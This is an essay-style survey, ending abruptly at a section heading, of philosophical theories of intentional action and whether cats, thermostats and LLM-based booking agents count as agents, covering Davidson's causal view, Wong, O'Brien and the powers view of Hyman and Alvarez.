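# Conditions for intentional action in non-human agents

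## Action, intention and the question about animals and machines

In the philosophy of action, an action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it or in it. An intentional action is one the agent does on purpose or for a reason. Hardly anyone disputes that someone who walks to the shop to buy milk acts intentionally. Philosophers have long argued about whether a cat can act intentionally, and more recently about whether computer programs that carry out tasks for people can.

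Doubts about whether animals act go back at least to Aristotle, who allowed that animals move voluntarily but reserved *praxis*, or action proper, for mature human beings because he thought only they deliberate. Later sceptics have mostly argued that acting requires certain features that animals lack, so animals do not act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out this argument as a schema. A defender can reply that acting requires less than the sceptic supposes, or that animals have the required features. The schema applies equally well to machines if the sceptic replaces deliberation with understanding or a living body, and the same two replies are available.

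Ordinary speech does not settle whether animals and machines act intentionally. People say that the squirrel is digging because it thinks there are nuts in the yard, and they mean it literally. But they also say, as the philosopher Hong Yu Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), that volcanoes destroy villages and that detergent cleans stains, and nobody concludes from this that volcanoes and detergent are agents. Computer scientists' usage does not settle the question either. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, and Wong complains that the book does not defend the premise that artificial systems are agents.

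### Doing and undergoing

When a fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log passive. In this broad sense, agents are everywhere. Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* (2025) gives the example of cyanide, which is a toxic agent because it has the power to harm living things. Most philosophers of action are interested in a narrower sense, and they usually illustrate it with an example from Harry Frankfurt's 1978 article "The Problem of Action".

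When a spider walks along the ground, it acts. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls, the legs go through much the same motions and carry the spider much the same way, but the spider only undergoes the movement. According to an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the difference is that the walking spider directly controls its own legs, and their movements have the aim of getting it from one place to another.

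Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct the argument Frankfurt built on this. The lives of spiders contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as human lives do. Spiders neither form intentions nor deliberate about what to do, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. It therefore cannot explain the same contrast in human beings.

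Frankfurt's argument depends mostly on the claim that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. Someone who thinks intention is essential to human action can reply that people have the spider's contrast and a further one, between what they do for reasons and everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a similar fallback, in which a theory built on intention can cover one central kind of agency, with simpler kinds alongside it. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that philosophers who start from human intentional action then find it hard to say anything positive about the simpler kinds. Even if Frankfurt's argument succeeds in showing that spiders act, it leaves open whether they act intentionally, since a spider might do things without doing any of them for a reason.

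Bianchi notices that Frankfurt's way of posing the problem treats two contrasts as one. The first is between what an agent does and what happens to her, and the second is between what she does and what her parts do. When a woman walks to work, she does the walking, but it is her heart that beats and her bone marrow that makes blood cells. A drop of acid that burns her skin acts on her, but nothing acts on her in that way when her heart beats. She is passive with respect to the burn and merely inactive with respect to the heartbeat.

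The contrast between whole and part matters more in more complicated systems, because more goes on inside them. Philosophers call a thing integrated when its parts and systems work together so that what results is something the whole does. Some, such as John Hyman, whose theory Bianchi amends, treat integration as the mark of what a human being does as a whole.

### One action, several descriptions

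A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar in the kitchen. He flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally, because he has no idea that there is one. On the view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson shared, he performs a single action, which is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". Alvin Goldman and others allow that there may be several actions, with the flipping of the switch generating the rest. On either view, the question whether someone acted intentionally is incomplete without a description of what they did.

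A cat that catches a sparrow also lowers the number of sparrows in the garden. We shouldn't credit the cat with lowering the number on purpose, but its lack of thoughts about bird populations doesn't show that it did nothing on purpose. The cat acted intentionally if what it did was intentional under at least one description, such as "catching the bird".

Philosophers also use "intentional" in a second, technical sense, to describe mental states that are about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The belief that the light is off, for example, is about the light. The two senses are easy to confuse because many theories explain intentional actions in terms of intentional states. However, a creature could in principle have states about its surroundings and never do anything for a reason.

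### A cat, a thermostat and a booking agent

If any animal acts, a cat stalking a bird does. The cat creeps forward while the bird is feeding, freezes when it looks up, and changes direction when it hops to the left. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on action uses a stalking cat to illustrate a sense of acting that applies to animals but not to fire.

A thermostat closes an electrical circuit when the room falls below a set temperature and opens it again when the room has warmed up. It responds to its surroundings and keeps the room near a target. Almost nobody thinks it does this on purpose, so anyone who defends a theory that counts it as an intentional agent has to explain that result.

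The third case is harder. A traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday that lands before noon. The agent searches the airlines' sites, discards a flight that lands at one o'clock, finds that the cheapest remaining fare has sold out, takes the next cheapest, fills in the traveller's details and pays. The industry uses "AI agent" to mean a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory. Whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense is a separate question.

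The core of such a system is a language model, a neural network that developers first train to continue text and usually train further, with sample answers and rewards for good ones, to follow instructions and solve problems. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. To change anything outside the text, the system needs tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. When the model produces text in the format of a request to a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result (a list of fares, say) to the text. The model then continues from there, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. The network's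 internal settings normally stay fixed during a task, so the system retains information between steps mostly in the accumulated text, or in notes that the software stores and later puts back into the text. Developers call this retained information the system's memory.

The distinction between wholes and parts is hard to apply to language models. One run of the network produces the probabilities for one token, and this seems much more like a heartbeat than like a walk to work. If anything in the system books a flight, it is presumably something larger than a single run, and it isn't obvious what that is.

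### Wong's two problems

Wong separates two questions that philosophers tend to treat as one. The problem of action is whether a piece of behaviour is an exercise of the system's agency or something that merely happens to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly written about healthy adult humans, who are clearly agents, so they went straight to the problem of action. They can't skip the problem of agenthood for infants, spiders and programs, whose status as agents is in doubt.

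Wong distinguishes an output that a program produces through what it has learned from one caused by a glitch in a circuit. The pair looks a little like the walking spider and the spider on strings, but Wong warns that drawing this distinction does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense. The warning seems right, since a thermostat can also work properly or jam, and nobody concludes that it acts when it works. Still, the order between the two problems is not strict, because judging whether the cat is an agent requires at least a rough idea of which of its movements would count as actions.

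In the existing research, Wong finds two approaches to deciding whether a system is an agent. The architectural approach resembles physiology. Researchers start with systems that everyone accepts as agents, ask what inner organisation gives them the capacity to act, and extrapolate from there. Theories that take this approach otherwise have little in common. Some require a faculty of reason, so that an agent can say why it is doing what it is doing. Some start from the nervous system and contrast flexible behaviour under central control with reflexes. Others require life, or something like it, on the grounds that a system has goals of its own only if those goals help keep it going.

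The behavioural approach is more like the work of a field biologist who meets an unknown species and cannot look inside it. The observer watches, perhaps interacts, and asks whether the behaviour makes sense only as that of an agent. Wong classes Alan Turing's 1950 test as behavioural, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Wong also includes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

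Wong objects that the architectural approach is chauvinistic. A theorist who starts with human beings is likely to build human features into the definition of action. If action requires reason and reason requires language, cats are excluded before anyone has observed their behavior. If action requires a central nervous system, the definition excludes all single-celled organisms, although Tyler Burge has argued that some of them act, and any machine whose control is distributed across many components. Such architectures may be unable to support agency, but Wong argues that this claim needs a better reason than the fact that familiar agents have a different architecture.

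The behavioural approach errs in the opposite direction, by attributing agency too readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers readily described the shapes as agents. A stricter test would catch some of these mistakes. Turing's test is strict about the wrong thing, since it demands resemblance to a human talker, which is another form of chauvinism and rules out the cat. But Wong thinks a problem would remain however strict the test. Suppose the cat in the grass turned out to be a puppet that someone was steering by radio. Its movements would be as subtle as before, but everyone would stop treating it as the agent of them. People who attribute agency on the basis of behaviour seem to assume something about how the behaviour is produced, and they withdraw the attribution when that assumption fails.

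Wong therefore wants to use both approaches, studying behaviour to keep the inquiry open to unfamiliar kinds of agent and architecture to check what the behaviour suggests. Wong applies them to ChatGPT. On the behavioural side, Wong cites an experiment in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. On the architectural side, developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and this might be said to give a system goals of a sort. Wong still does not call ChatGPT an agent, for two reasons. First, the models of the time did badly on puzzles that test abstraction, one of the narrower abilities on which broad abilities normally depend in people and higher animals. Second, researchers understood how developers trained the models much better than how the training produced the models' abilities.

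The evidence from puzzles is dated because models have since become far better at reasoning tests. The gap in understanding has lasted longer. High scores would not settle the matter, even on tests called agency benchmarks. These tests set tasks, such as planning a trip, that require agency when a human does them. Wong doubts that success shows more than that people normally describe such tasks in terms of action, and the same doubt applies to the flight to Lisbon.

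### Powers, substances, forms and artefacts

One family of architectural theories descends from Aristotle and is framed in terms of powers. A power is a thing's capacity to bring about or undergo a certain kind of change. A flame has the power to burn paper, and paper has the power to catch fire. These powers leave no room for choice, since dry paper burns when a flame is held to it in ordinary air. A two-way power is one that its bearer can either exercise or not exercise in the same circumstances. For example, someone who can raise an arm can apparently also leave it where it is in the same situation. Many philosophers take two-way powers to be the mark of agency, while others doubt that anything has them.

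Powers belong to things of the kind philosophers call substances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* (2004) contrasts substances with properties and events. Fido the dog is a substance, whereas his colour is a property and his barking at the postman is an event. Fido can grow fat or go grey and still be Fido. A heap of sand is not a substance, because nothing unifies the grains except that they lie together.

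Aristotle held that a substance is matter organised by a form that makes it one thing of its kind, a view called hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form. Skrzypek (2023), in *Form and Matter*, explains it with a dining table that arrives in a box. All of the table's matter is in the box, but there is no table until someone fits the parts together in the right way, and that arrangement is the table's form. A rabbit's form can't be an arrangement of this kind, because a rabbit constantly replaces and rearranges its parts yet stays the same rabbit. Skrzypek suggests that an organism's form is more like an activity, the metabolism, growth and self-regulation that make up its life.

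The table is also an artefact, a thing that an agent made for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks the usual definition into three conditions. The maker must produce the thing intentionally, which excludes wood shavings; must modify some material, which excludes a stick thrown for a dog; and must have a purpose for the product, which excludes the scraps from an idly torn sheet of paper. The thermostat and the booking agent meet all three conditions and the cat does not, although selective breeding makes some domestic animals harder to classify.

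Aristotle held that natural things have their origin in themselves and that artefacts have theirs in the mind of a maker, and he doubted whether artefacts were substances at all. If he was right to doubt it, having a form is not enough to make something a substance, since a table has a form. His doubt also suggests a quick way to exclude machines. Someone who holds that only substances can act, and that no artefact is a substance, can dismiss the booking agent without examining what it does, though both premises are open to dispute.

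### What depends on the answer

Responsibility is the most practical matter at stake. Ferrero observes in *Action* that actions are the primary targets of accountability and moral evaluation. Suppose the booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday. If nothing in the system acted, any blame must fall on the people who built, sold or used it, but they may still bear all of the blame even if the system did act. Agency is at best one of several conditions for responsibility, since on most accounts a cat acts when it kills a bird, yet nobody holds the cat responsible.

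Moral status, meaning whether a being matters for its own sake, may also depend on agency, since an agent has ends of its own that others can thwart. Many philosophers instead base moral status on the capacity to feel, so for them, deciding whether a being is an agent would not settle whether it has moral status. Moral questions have also influenced the study of agency. Wong credits the recognition of animal rights with drawing attention to the problem of agenthood.

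There are five competing views of what intentional action, or the agency underlying it, requires. On the causal view, which Davidson's work made standard, an intentional action is a movement caused in the right way by suitable mental states, such as a belief and a desire. On the powers view, action is a substance exercising its power to bring about change, and many defenders of this view add that the action belongs to the agent only if its psychological and physical powers work as a unit. Helen Steward holds that an agent settles what its body does, making it move one way when it could have moved another, and that many animals do this. For Anscombe and her followers, human intentional action requires practical knowledge, which is an agent's knowledge of what it is intentionally doing, held without needing to observe itself. On the functional view, agency depends on how a system behaves and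 how its internal states work together, so in principle it does not matter whether the system is an animal or a machine.

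## The causal view of intentional action

On the causal view, a person acts intentionally when their mental states both make sense of a movement and cause it. Suppose Larry walks to the barber's because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. His desire and belief cause the walk, and they also rationalise it, in the philosophical sense that they show what counted in its favour from his point of view. Unlike the everyday word, the term doesn't suggest that he is making excuses.

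Aristotle held a similar view, but it was out of favour by the middle of the twentieth century. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time were convinced that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not name a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. Davidson's 1963 paper, the first in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), did the most to change their minds.

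According to Davidson, the primary reason for an action consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action, under a certain description, is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles and passing whims, and the agent need not think the action worthwhile. A man might long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing that he would be right to do it. Davidson also claims that the primary reason for an action is its cause, which gives the causal view its name.

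Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a belief paired with a desire, but he had given this up by 1978. Someone can intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or ever starting to build it, so the intention must be a state in its own right. Michael Bratman has also argued that desires don't settle what a person will do. A person can want clean teeth, know that dentists clean teeth, and still not set off for the dentist until they intend to go. Many causal theorists therefore now hold that beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which then leads to the movement.

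### The argument from "because"

Davidson argued against philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, among them A. I. Melden, who held that a reason explains an action by revealing its point. For example, an observer who learns that a driver raised his arm to signal can fit the movement into a familiar pattern of junctions and traffic rules. Melden thought this kind of understanding did not involve causes.

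Davidson agreed that reasons reveal the point of an action but thought this left something out, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get both at the barber's. Either desire would make sense of his going, so if he went only for the haircut, the two reasons must differ in some other way. On Davidson's view, the difference is that only the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go. The same difficulty arises with Melden's driver, who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He knows he ought to signal, but he may have raised his arm to wave to a friend.

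Davidson acknowledged that this argument rests on the lack of a better explanation, and opponents have tried to supply one. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon appeal to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted dull, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. On their view, these facts depend on the purposive structure of her action and not on causes. But the test fails when the agent has a second reason that would have led to the same action. Suppose Larry went for a haircut, but would have gone for the soda if he hadn't wanted the haircut. Because he would have gone either way, the test wrongly implies that he didn't go for the haircut. A causal theorist can easily explain why the haircut was his reason, since his desire for the soda was only a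 backup and didn't cause him to go.

Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a desire to signal is part of what makes a movement a signal. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun's rays and the burn are still two different things.

Other critics objected that causes require laws and that no strict law connects wanting haircuts with visiting barbers. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that one is needed. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in quite different terms. For actions, these may be the terms of neurology or physics.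 This reply also matters for animals and machines, because it means the view doesn't require the states that cause actions to have any particular physical makeup.

### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson himself raised the hardest problem for the view in a 1973 paper. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they cause his hands to let go, but he doesn't let go intentionally, and it seems that he doesn't do anything at all.

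Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson considered adding that the climber's belief and desire must first make him want to loosen his hold, but this new desire might also unnerve him in the same way. The theory must therefore require that the states cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

Deviance can also occur outside the body. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fires the gun intentionally but doesn't intentionally kill his victim. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser suggest, roughly, that a result is intentional only if it comes about in accordance with the agent's plan. This seems to solve the problem here, because the gunman's plan did not include a stampede. It doesn't help with the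 climber, because in his case the deviance occurs between his mental states and the movement of his hands.

The most promising replies to cases like the climber's rely on guidance. Harry Frankfurt argued that philosophers had concentrated too much on what comes before an action and too little on what happens while the agent is performing it. Kieran Setiya develops the point by requiring that the agent's desire cause the behaviour and then continue to guide it towards its object. A climber who lets go on purpose will open his fingers wider if the rope sticks to his gloves, and will try something else if he notices that a latch still fastens the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would not adjust in either case. Several causal theorists, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, make this kind of sensitivity part of their account of what it means for behaviour to be caused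 in the right way.

Guidance is a real difference between the two climbers, and an observer could test for it. But "guiding" can't just mean that the agent is in control, because control is part of what the theory is supposed to explain. If it means only that feedback corrects the movement, then a thermostat has guidance too, and the theory must rely on beliefs and desires to exclude it. Very quick actions are also a problem, since someone can flick a switch before there is time to correct the movement. A causal theorist can say that the movement would have been corrected had there been time, but must then specify which corrections matter.

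According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreed solution, though rival theories may face similar problems. Even without a solution, the climber example refutes only the claim that causation by a suitable belief and desire is enough for intentional action. It doesn't refute the claim that such causation is necessary, which is the only claim the argument from "because" supports.

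### Davidson on creatures without language

A cat stalking a bird easily meets the guidance requirement, because it changes its path whenever the bird moves. Davidson nevertheless denied that cats act intentionally, because he held that they have no beliefs.

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Most people would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks exactly what the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and he asks whether the dog then believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He argues that a creature can hardly believe anything about a tree as a tree unless it has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. He sees nothing in the dog's behaviour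 that would justify attributing these beliefs to it.

These questions show at most that it is hard to say what a dog believes. Davidson's main argument has a stronger conclusion. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out its two premises: a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, and it has that concept only if it has language. Therefore, only creatures with language have beliefs.

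Davidson supports the first premise with an example about surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought that having any beliefs involves being able to grasp this contrast between what one believes and what is so. He supports the second premise by claiming that a creature gets the contrast from communication. In what he calls triangulation, two speakers respond to the same object and to each other's responses, which allows each of them to notice that one of them may be wrong.

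For Davidson, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and a reason includes a belief. He thought cats have no beliefs, so on his view a cat never acts intentionally. He also held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Together, these claims imply that a cat never acts at all, and that its stalking is no more an action than its heartbeat. Davidson seems never to have drawn this conclusion in print, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his definition of action commits him to it.

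According to Roskies, the argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of a belief". The phrase could mean a full understanding that creatures have beliefs which may be true or false, or something weaker, such as a sense that the world is independent of oneself. On the stronger reading, the first premise is hard to accept, since small children seem to have beliefs well before they can think about beliefs. On the weaker reading, it is unclear why the concept should require language. Drawing on developmental and comparative psychology, Roskies concludes that no single reading makes both premises true, and that switching readings between premises makes the argument invalid.

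Other philosophers describe states that are weaker than Davidson's beliefs but can still serve as reasons. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, holds that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". For instance, an animal might work out who outranks whom in its group and act on the result, yet be unable to make the same kind of inference about anything else. Hurley still requires that the animal's reasons be coherent and that it be able to make mistakes, but thinks it can meet both requirements without a general ability to reason. Fred Dretske's account is less demanding still, requiring only that a representation of the world governs the behaviour and that the animal learned this response.

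Attributing weaker states requires care, because they may explain no more than a simpler mechanism would. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire does. But if weaker states can cause intentional action, we can keep the causal view and reject only Davidson's theory of belief.

Critics of the causal view argue that a theory is wrong if it implies that a hunting cat isn't acting. Helen Steward points to research suggesting that children recognise agents before they attribute beliefs to anyone, and infers that the ordinary concept of an agent doesn't include belief. It is also hard to see how human agency could have developed, in evolution or in childhood, if nothing simpler came before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls scepticism about animal action moribund.

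The objection is decisive against the combination of claims Davidson defended, but less effective against the causal view in general, which includes no claim about language. A causal theorist can accept Hurley's account and count the cat as an intentional agent, or limit the theory to intentional action and use another theory for simpler creatures.

### The disappearing agent

A different objection applies even to adult human beings. According to the causal view, a belief and a desire cause a person's arm to rise, and the person seems to be merely the place where this happens. Melden complained that such a person would be a "helpless victim" of events. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* (McAdam, 2007) quotes Richard Taylor, who argued that a person is never identical with any of their states or with any event in them. If one of those states is the real cause of the movement, then the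 person is not its real cause.

Davidson thought the worry came from assuming that every cause needs a causer. On that assumption, either the agent causes the action by doing something else, which leads to a regress, or something other than the agent causes it, and the agent seems to be a victim. But some causes have no agent behind them. Davidson counts a person's reasons among these, so they can cause an action that is the person's own without anyone having to make them do so.

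McAdam describes a blunter reply, on which acting intentionally just is having one's beliefs and desires cause one's movements in the right way. Asking where the agent is in this account would then be like asking how a heart attack can be the sudden stopping of a heart. McAdam finds this reply too quick. Researchers could identify heart attacks with stopped hearts because a stopped heart explained the chest pains and the deaths. The causal view likewise has to explain what people already know about action, including that agents control what they do.

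In a well-known 1992 paper, David Velleman put the objection in terms of motives that people disown. He thought that when a man is moved by a desire he wants no part of, the man himself does not fully take part in what happens. Velleman's solution was to assign the agent's role to a motive that nobody can disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

Mele replies that no desire could play that part, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. For Mele, the agent is simply the human being who acts. Someone who acts on a disowned desire still acts, though in a defective way, so Mele suggests that the agent in Velleman's cases has shrunk rather than disappeared. Markus Schlosser agrees, and objects that Velleman implausibly divides agency into cases where the agent takes part and cases where the agent does not. Some critics say that the agent, as a persisting thing,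 causes the action directly, and that this cannot be reduced to causation by the agent's states. Schlosser argues that these critics have not explained what the agent's control consists in either.

Mele and Schlosser have a good answer to Velleman, since half-hearted action is still action. Taylor's version of the objection is harder to dismiss because it also applies to a giraffe reaching for a leaf, which disowns nothing. McAdam asks how a movement caused by a part or state of a thing can be a movement that the whole thing makes, and proposes a repair based on the functions of parts within a whole. Mele's reply may be enough for human beings, because everyone agrees that there is a human being who can act, but whether a machine involves anything that can act is part of the dispute.

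### O'Brien's conditions

O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, adds requirements for intentional agency one at a time, starting with the example of a bee. An intentional agent must be capable of purposeful behaviour, which follows a course that can be interrupted or completed. It must also have states that are about things and that help to produce, guide and explain the behaviour. A bee that registers nectar and flies to it plausibly meets these first requirements.

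Suppose the bee keeps flying at the nectar however much evidence it has of a barrier in the way. O'Brien takes this as a reason to require flexibility, the capacity to adjust one's behaviour to get past obstacles. An intentional agent must have this capacity but need not always use it, since people with compulsions repeat useless actions and are still agents.

To be flexible, the bee would have to be able to revise its information rationally when it learned about the barrier. It would also need desires. O'Brien imagines that registering nectar triggers the bee's flight directly, with no desire in between. A desire would represent the nectar as something to be reached, and learning about the barrier could then suppress that desire, so that the bee stopped its pointless efforts.

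Even with a desire, the bee would not be much more independent if its biology supplied the desire and its surroundings determined when the desire was suppressed. O'Brien says such a creature would be more a "site" of causal processes than a source of them. O'Brien therefore also requires an intentional agent to have some causal independence from the desires its biology or designer gave it.

O'Brien then introduces a computer that seems to meet every condition so far. Its designer has given it a desire-like state. When the computer is in a certain informational state, the desire-like state has an 80% chance of being suppressed and a 20% chance of producing and guiding purposeful behaviour. The designer does not directly determine which happens, so the computer has some independence from what the designer gave it. But it isn't clear that the computer itself controls anything.

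If the chance of suppression rises from 80% to 95%, the designer's desire moves the computer less often, but the computer gains no control over when this happens. In O'Brien's example, a cat stops stalking a pigeon because it sees a large dog approaching. Its fear of the dog explains why it gives up at that moment. Nothing comparable explains why the computer's desire is suppressed on one occasion and not on another.

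O'Brien therefore adds a final requirement, called Source, that an intentional agent must be able to control its purposeful behaviour. O'Brien leaves open whether a causal theory can explain such control, which is the disappearing agent problem again. Causal theorists can reply that the computer's psychology is too thin to support a verdict, and that its states need to be richer and to guide its behaviour in more detail. That seems fair, since no causal theorist claimed that randomness was enough for control. But the example undermines the common view that a machine becomes an agent once its designer can no longer predict its behaviour.

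O'Brien also considers requiring the ability to recognise reasons as reasons, or to choose between options, which a child may have and a cat may lack. These abilities seem better suited to distinguishing kinds of intentional agent than to defining intentional agency in general. O'Brien tentatively suggests that all intentional agents share a first-person perspective, so that there is something it is like to be them and their feelings help to guide what they do. This would exclude any machine that feels nothing, but O'Brien concedes that such a machine might still seem to be an intentional agent. The requirement also adds to the causal view, which can define beliefs and desires entirely by what they do.

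### Machines on the causal view

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard causal theory implies that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its mental states would cause the right movements in the right way. The being need not be alive or have a natural origin. A machine whose states played the roles of belief, desire and intention would act intentionally. A thermostat would not, because its temperature reading operates a switch but does not combine with other information and aims as a belief does.

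The booking agent from the previous section is a better candidate. It rejects a flight that lands at one o'clock, as it should if it wants a flight that lands before noon and believes that this one doesn't. Davidson's argument from "because" shows that this desire and belief must also cause the rejection if they are the reason for it. The system may print that it rejected the flight for landing too late when the flight's position on the page caused the rejection. The printed reason would then make sense of the behaviour without being the reason for it. Establishing the real reason would take evidence about the causes inside the system, not just a sensible explanation in its output.

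Deviance can occur in software too. If the traveller's request made the program crash, and the crash happened to submit a payment for exactly the right flight, the request would have caused the purchase, but nothing would have bought the ticket on purpose. The system in the original example, by contrast, switches to the next cheapest fare when the first sells out, which is the kind of adjustment that defenders of guidance look for. But the randomness in how it picks each token gives it no more control than O'Brien's computer has.

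Causal theorists and followers of Daniel Dennett disagree about what else intentional action requires. For Dennett's followers, it is enough that attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps to predict its behaviour, so there is no obvious obstacle to counting some machines as intentional agents. Most causal theorists require real internal states with the right content. Whether language models have such states is a question for the functional view of agency.

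Davidson's requirement of language excludes cats but does not, on the face of it, exclude a system that converses fluently. But Davidson did not think that producing sentences was enough. He thought that a thinker must also have interacted with another creature in a shared world. Montminy objects in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be capable of such interaction, not that it must already have taken part in it. If that is right, a lack of such interaction in a machine's past would not by itself prevent it from having beliefs.

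On the causal view, it also does not matter that a machine's aims come from its developers or users, just as a cat's hunger still moves it even though the hunger came from evolution. It is harder to say whether a booking agent's states belong to the network, the software that runs it, or the two together. Mele can say that the agent in human action is the human being, but nobody has an equally obvious answer for the booking agent.

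## The powers view and the integrated agent

Critics of the causal view object that it gives a person's beliefs and desires the role that belongs to the person. John Hyman, Maria Alvarez and Erasmus Mayr start instead with the thing that acts, and hold that an action is a substance's causing a change by exercising one of its powers. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman gives the example of Paul melting butter in a pan. Paul is able to melt butter, butter is liable to melt, and Paul's action is his causing the butter to melt.

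The sun can melt butter, and on the powers view it acts when it does. Acid likewise acts when it dissolves zinc, and a spider acts when it spins a web. "Agent" and "patient" are roles, so one thing can be both. A boxer is the agent of the punches he lands and the patient of the punches he takes.

Hyman argues that ordinary verbs of action show no sign of a double meaning, although many philosophers would say that the sun acts only in a manner of speaking. "Build" means the same in "Paul built a shed" and "The wasps built a nest". Someone who hears these sentences will assume that Paul knew what he was doing and won't assume this about the wasps, but the difference doesn't come from the meaning of the verb. Similarly, someone who hears that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square will assume that he was wearing clothes, but "walk" means the same when a cat does it. A few verbs do imply something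 about the agent's mind, such as "murder", which doesn't apply to a shark that kills someone.

This shows that ordinary talk of action doesn't presuppose intention, but not that philosophers should care about so broad a category. Hyman has a better argument for caring about it: the narrow definition confuses being active with doing something voluntarily. A child who happily lets a parent carry her upstairs is voluntarily passive. A man who treads on an ant without noticing is active, since he kills it, but he doesn't kill it voluntarily.

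Hyman traces part of the confusion to John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that a ball that strikes another passes on the motion it received but produces none. Locke concluded that our idea of real action comes from moving our own bodies at will. But if producing motion means adding to the world's total, then by Locke's standard neither people nor anything else in nature would act, because the conservation of energy holds for human bodies as much as for billiard balls.

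### Actions, events and agents as causes

Davidson held that a man's raising his arm and the arm's rising may be the same event. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, deny that actions are events. They argue that to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, and causing a change can't be the same as the change itself, just as killing Caesar isn't the same as Caesar's death. They call the arm's rising the result of the action. Jennifer Hornsby once proposed that the action is an earlier event inside the body that causes the arm to rise. Alvarez and Hyman object that we often see people raise their arms, which on her proposal would be impossible without special equipment.

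Defenders of the powers view accept that events in the nervous system cause a person's arm to rise, but they say that the person causes it to rise as well, and that the two explanations don't compete. A chemist who describes what happens when acid corrodes metal explains how the acid has the power to corrode it. Similarly, a description of what happens in the nerves and muscles explains how a person is able to raise an arm.

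Alvarez and Hyman also think that Velleman's worry about the disappearing agent involves a mistaken inference. Even if every event that has a cause has another event among its causes, it doesn't follow that only events cause things, and only that stronger claim would leave no room for agents. A causal theorist can still insist that the acid's corroding the metal consists only of the chemical events. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that anyone can explain agency entirely in terms of events, but they don't prove it impossible.

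The powers view also differs from the older theory of agent causation. Richard Taylor and Roderick Chisholm held that an action is an event that an agent causes. *Agent causation* defends the idea that people are "not wholly moved movers", and treats causation by agents as a different kind from causation by events. Alvarez and Hyman object to the older theory by asking whether causing the event is itself an action. If it is, the agent must cause that too, and nobody could do one thing without doing infinitely many. If it isn't, the theory needs a principle for deciding which causings are actions, and Alvarez and Hyman find none that works.

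Alvarez and Hyman's view avoids the regress because an agent who raises an arm causes the arm to rise but doesn't cause the raising. It also requires no special kind of causation, since a person causes an arm to rise in the same sense that acid causes zinc to dissolve. Taylor argued that acid can't be an agent because it is never up to the acid whether the zinc dissolves. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid can't choose whether to exercise its power.

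### Hyman's integration condition

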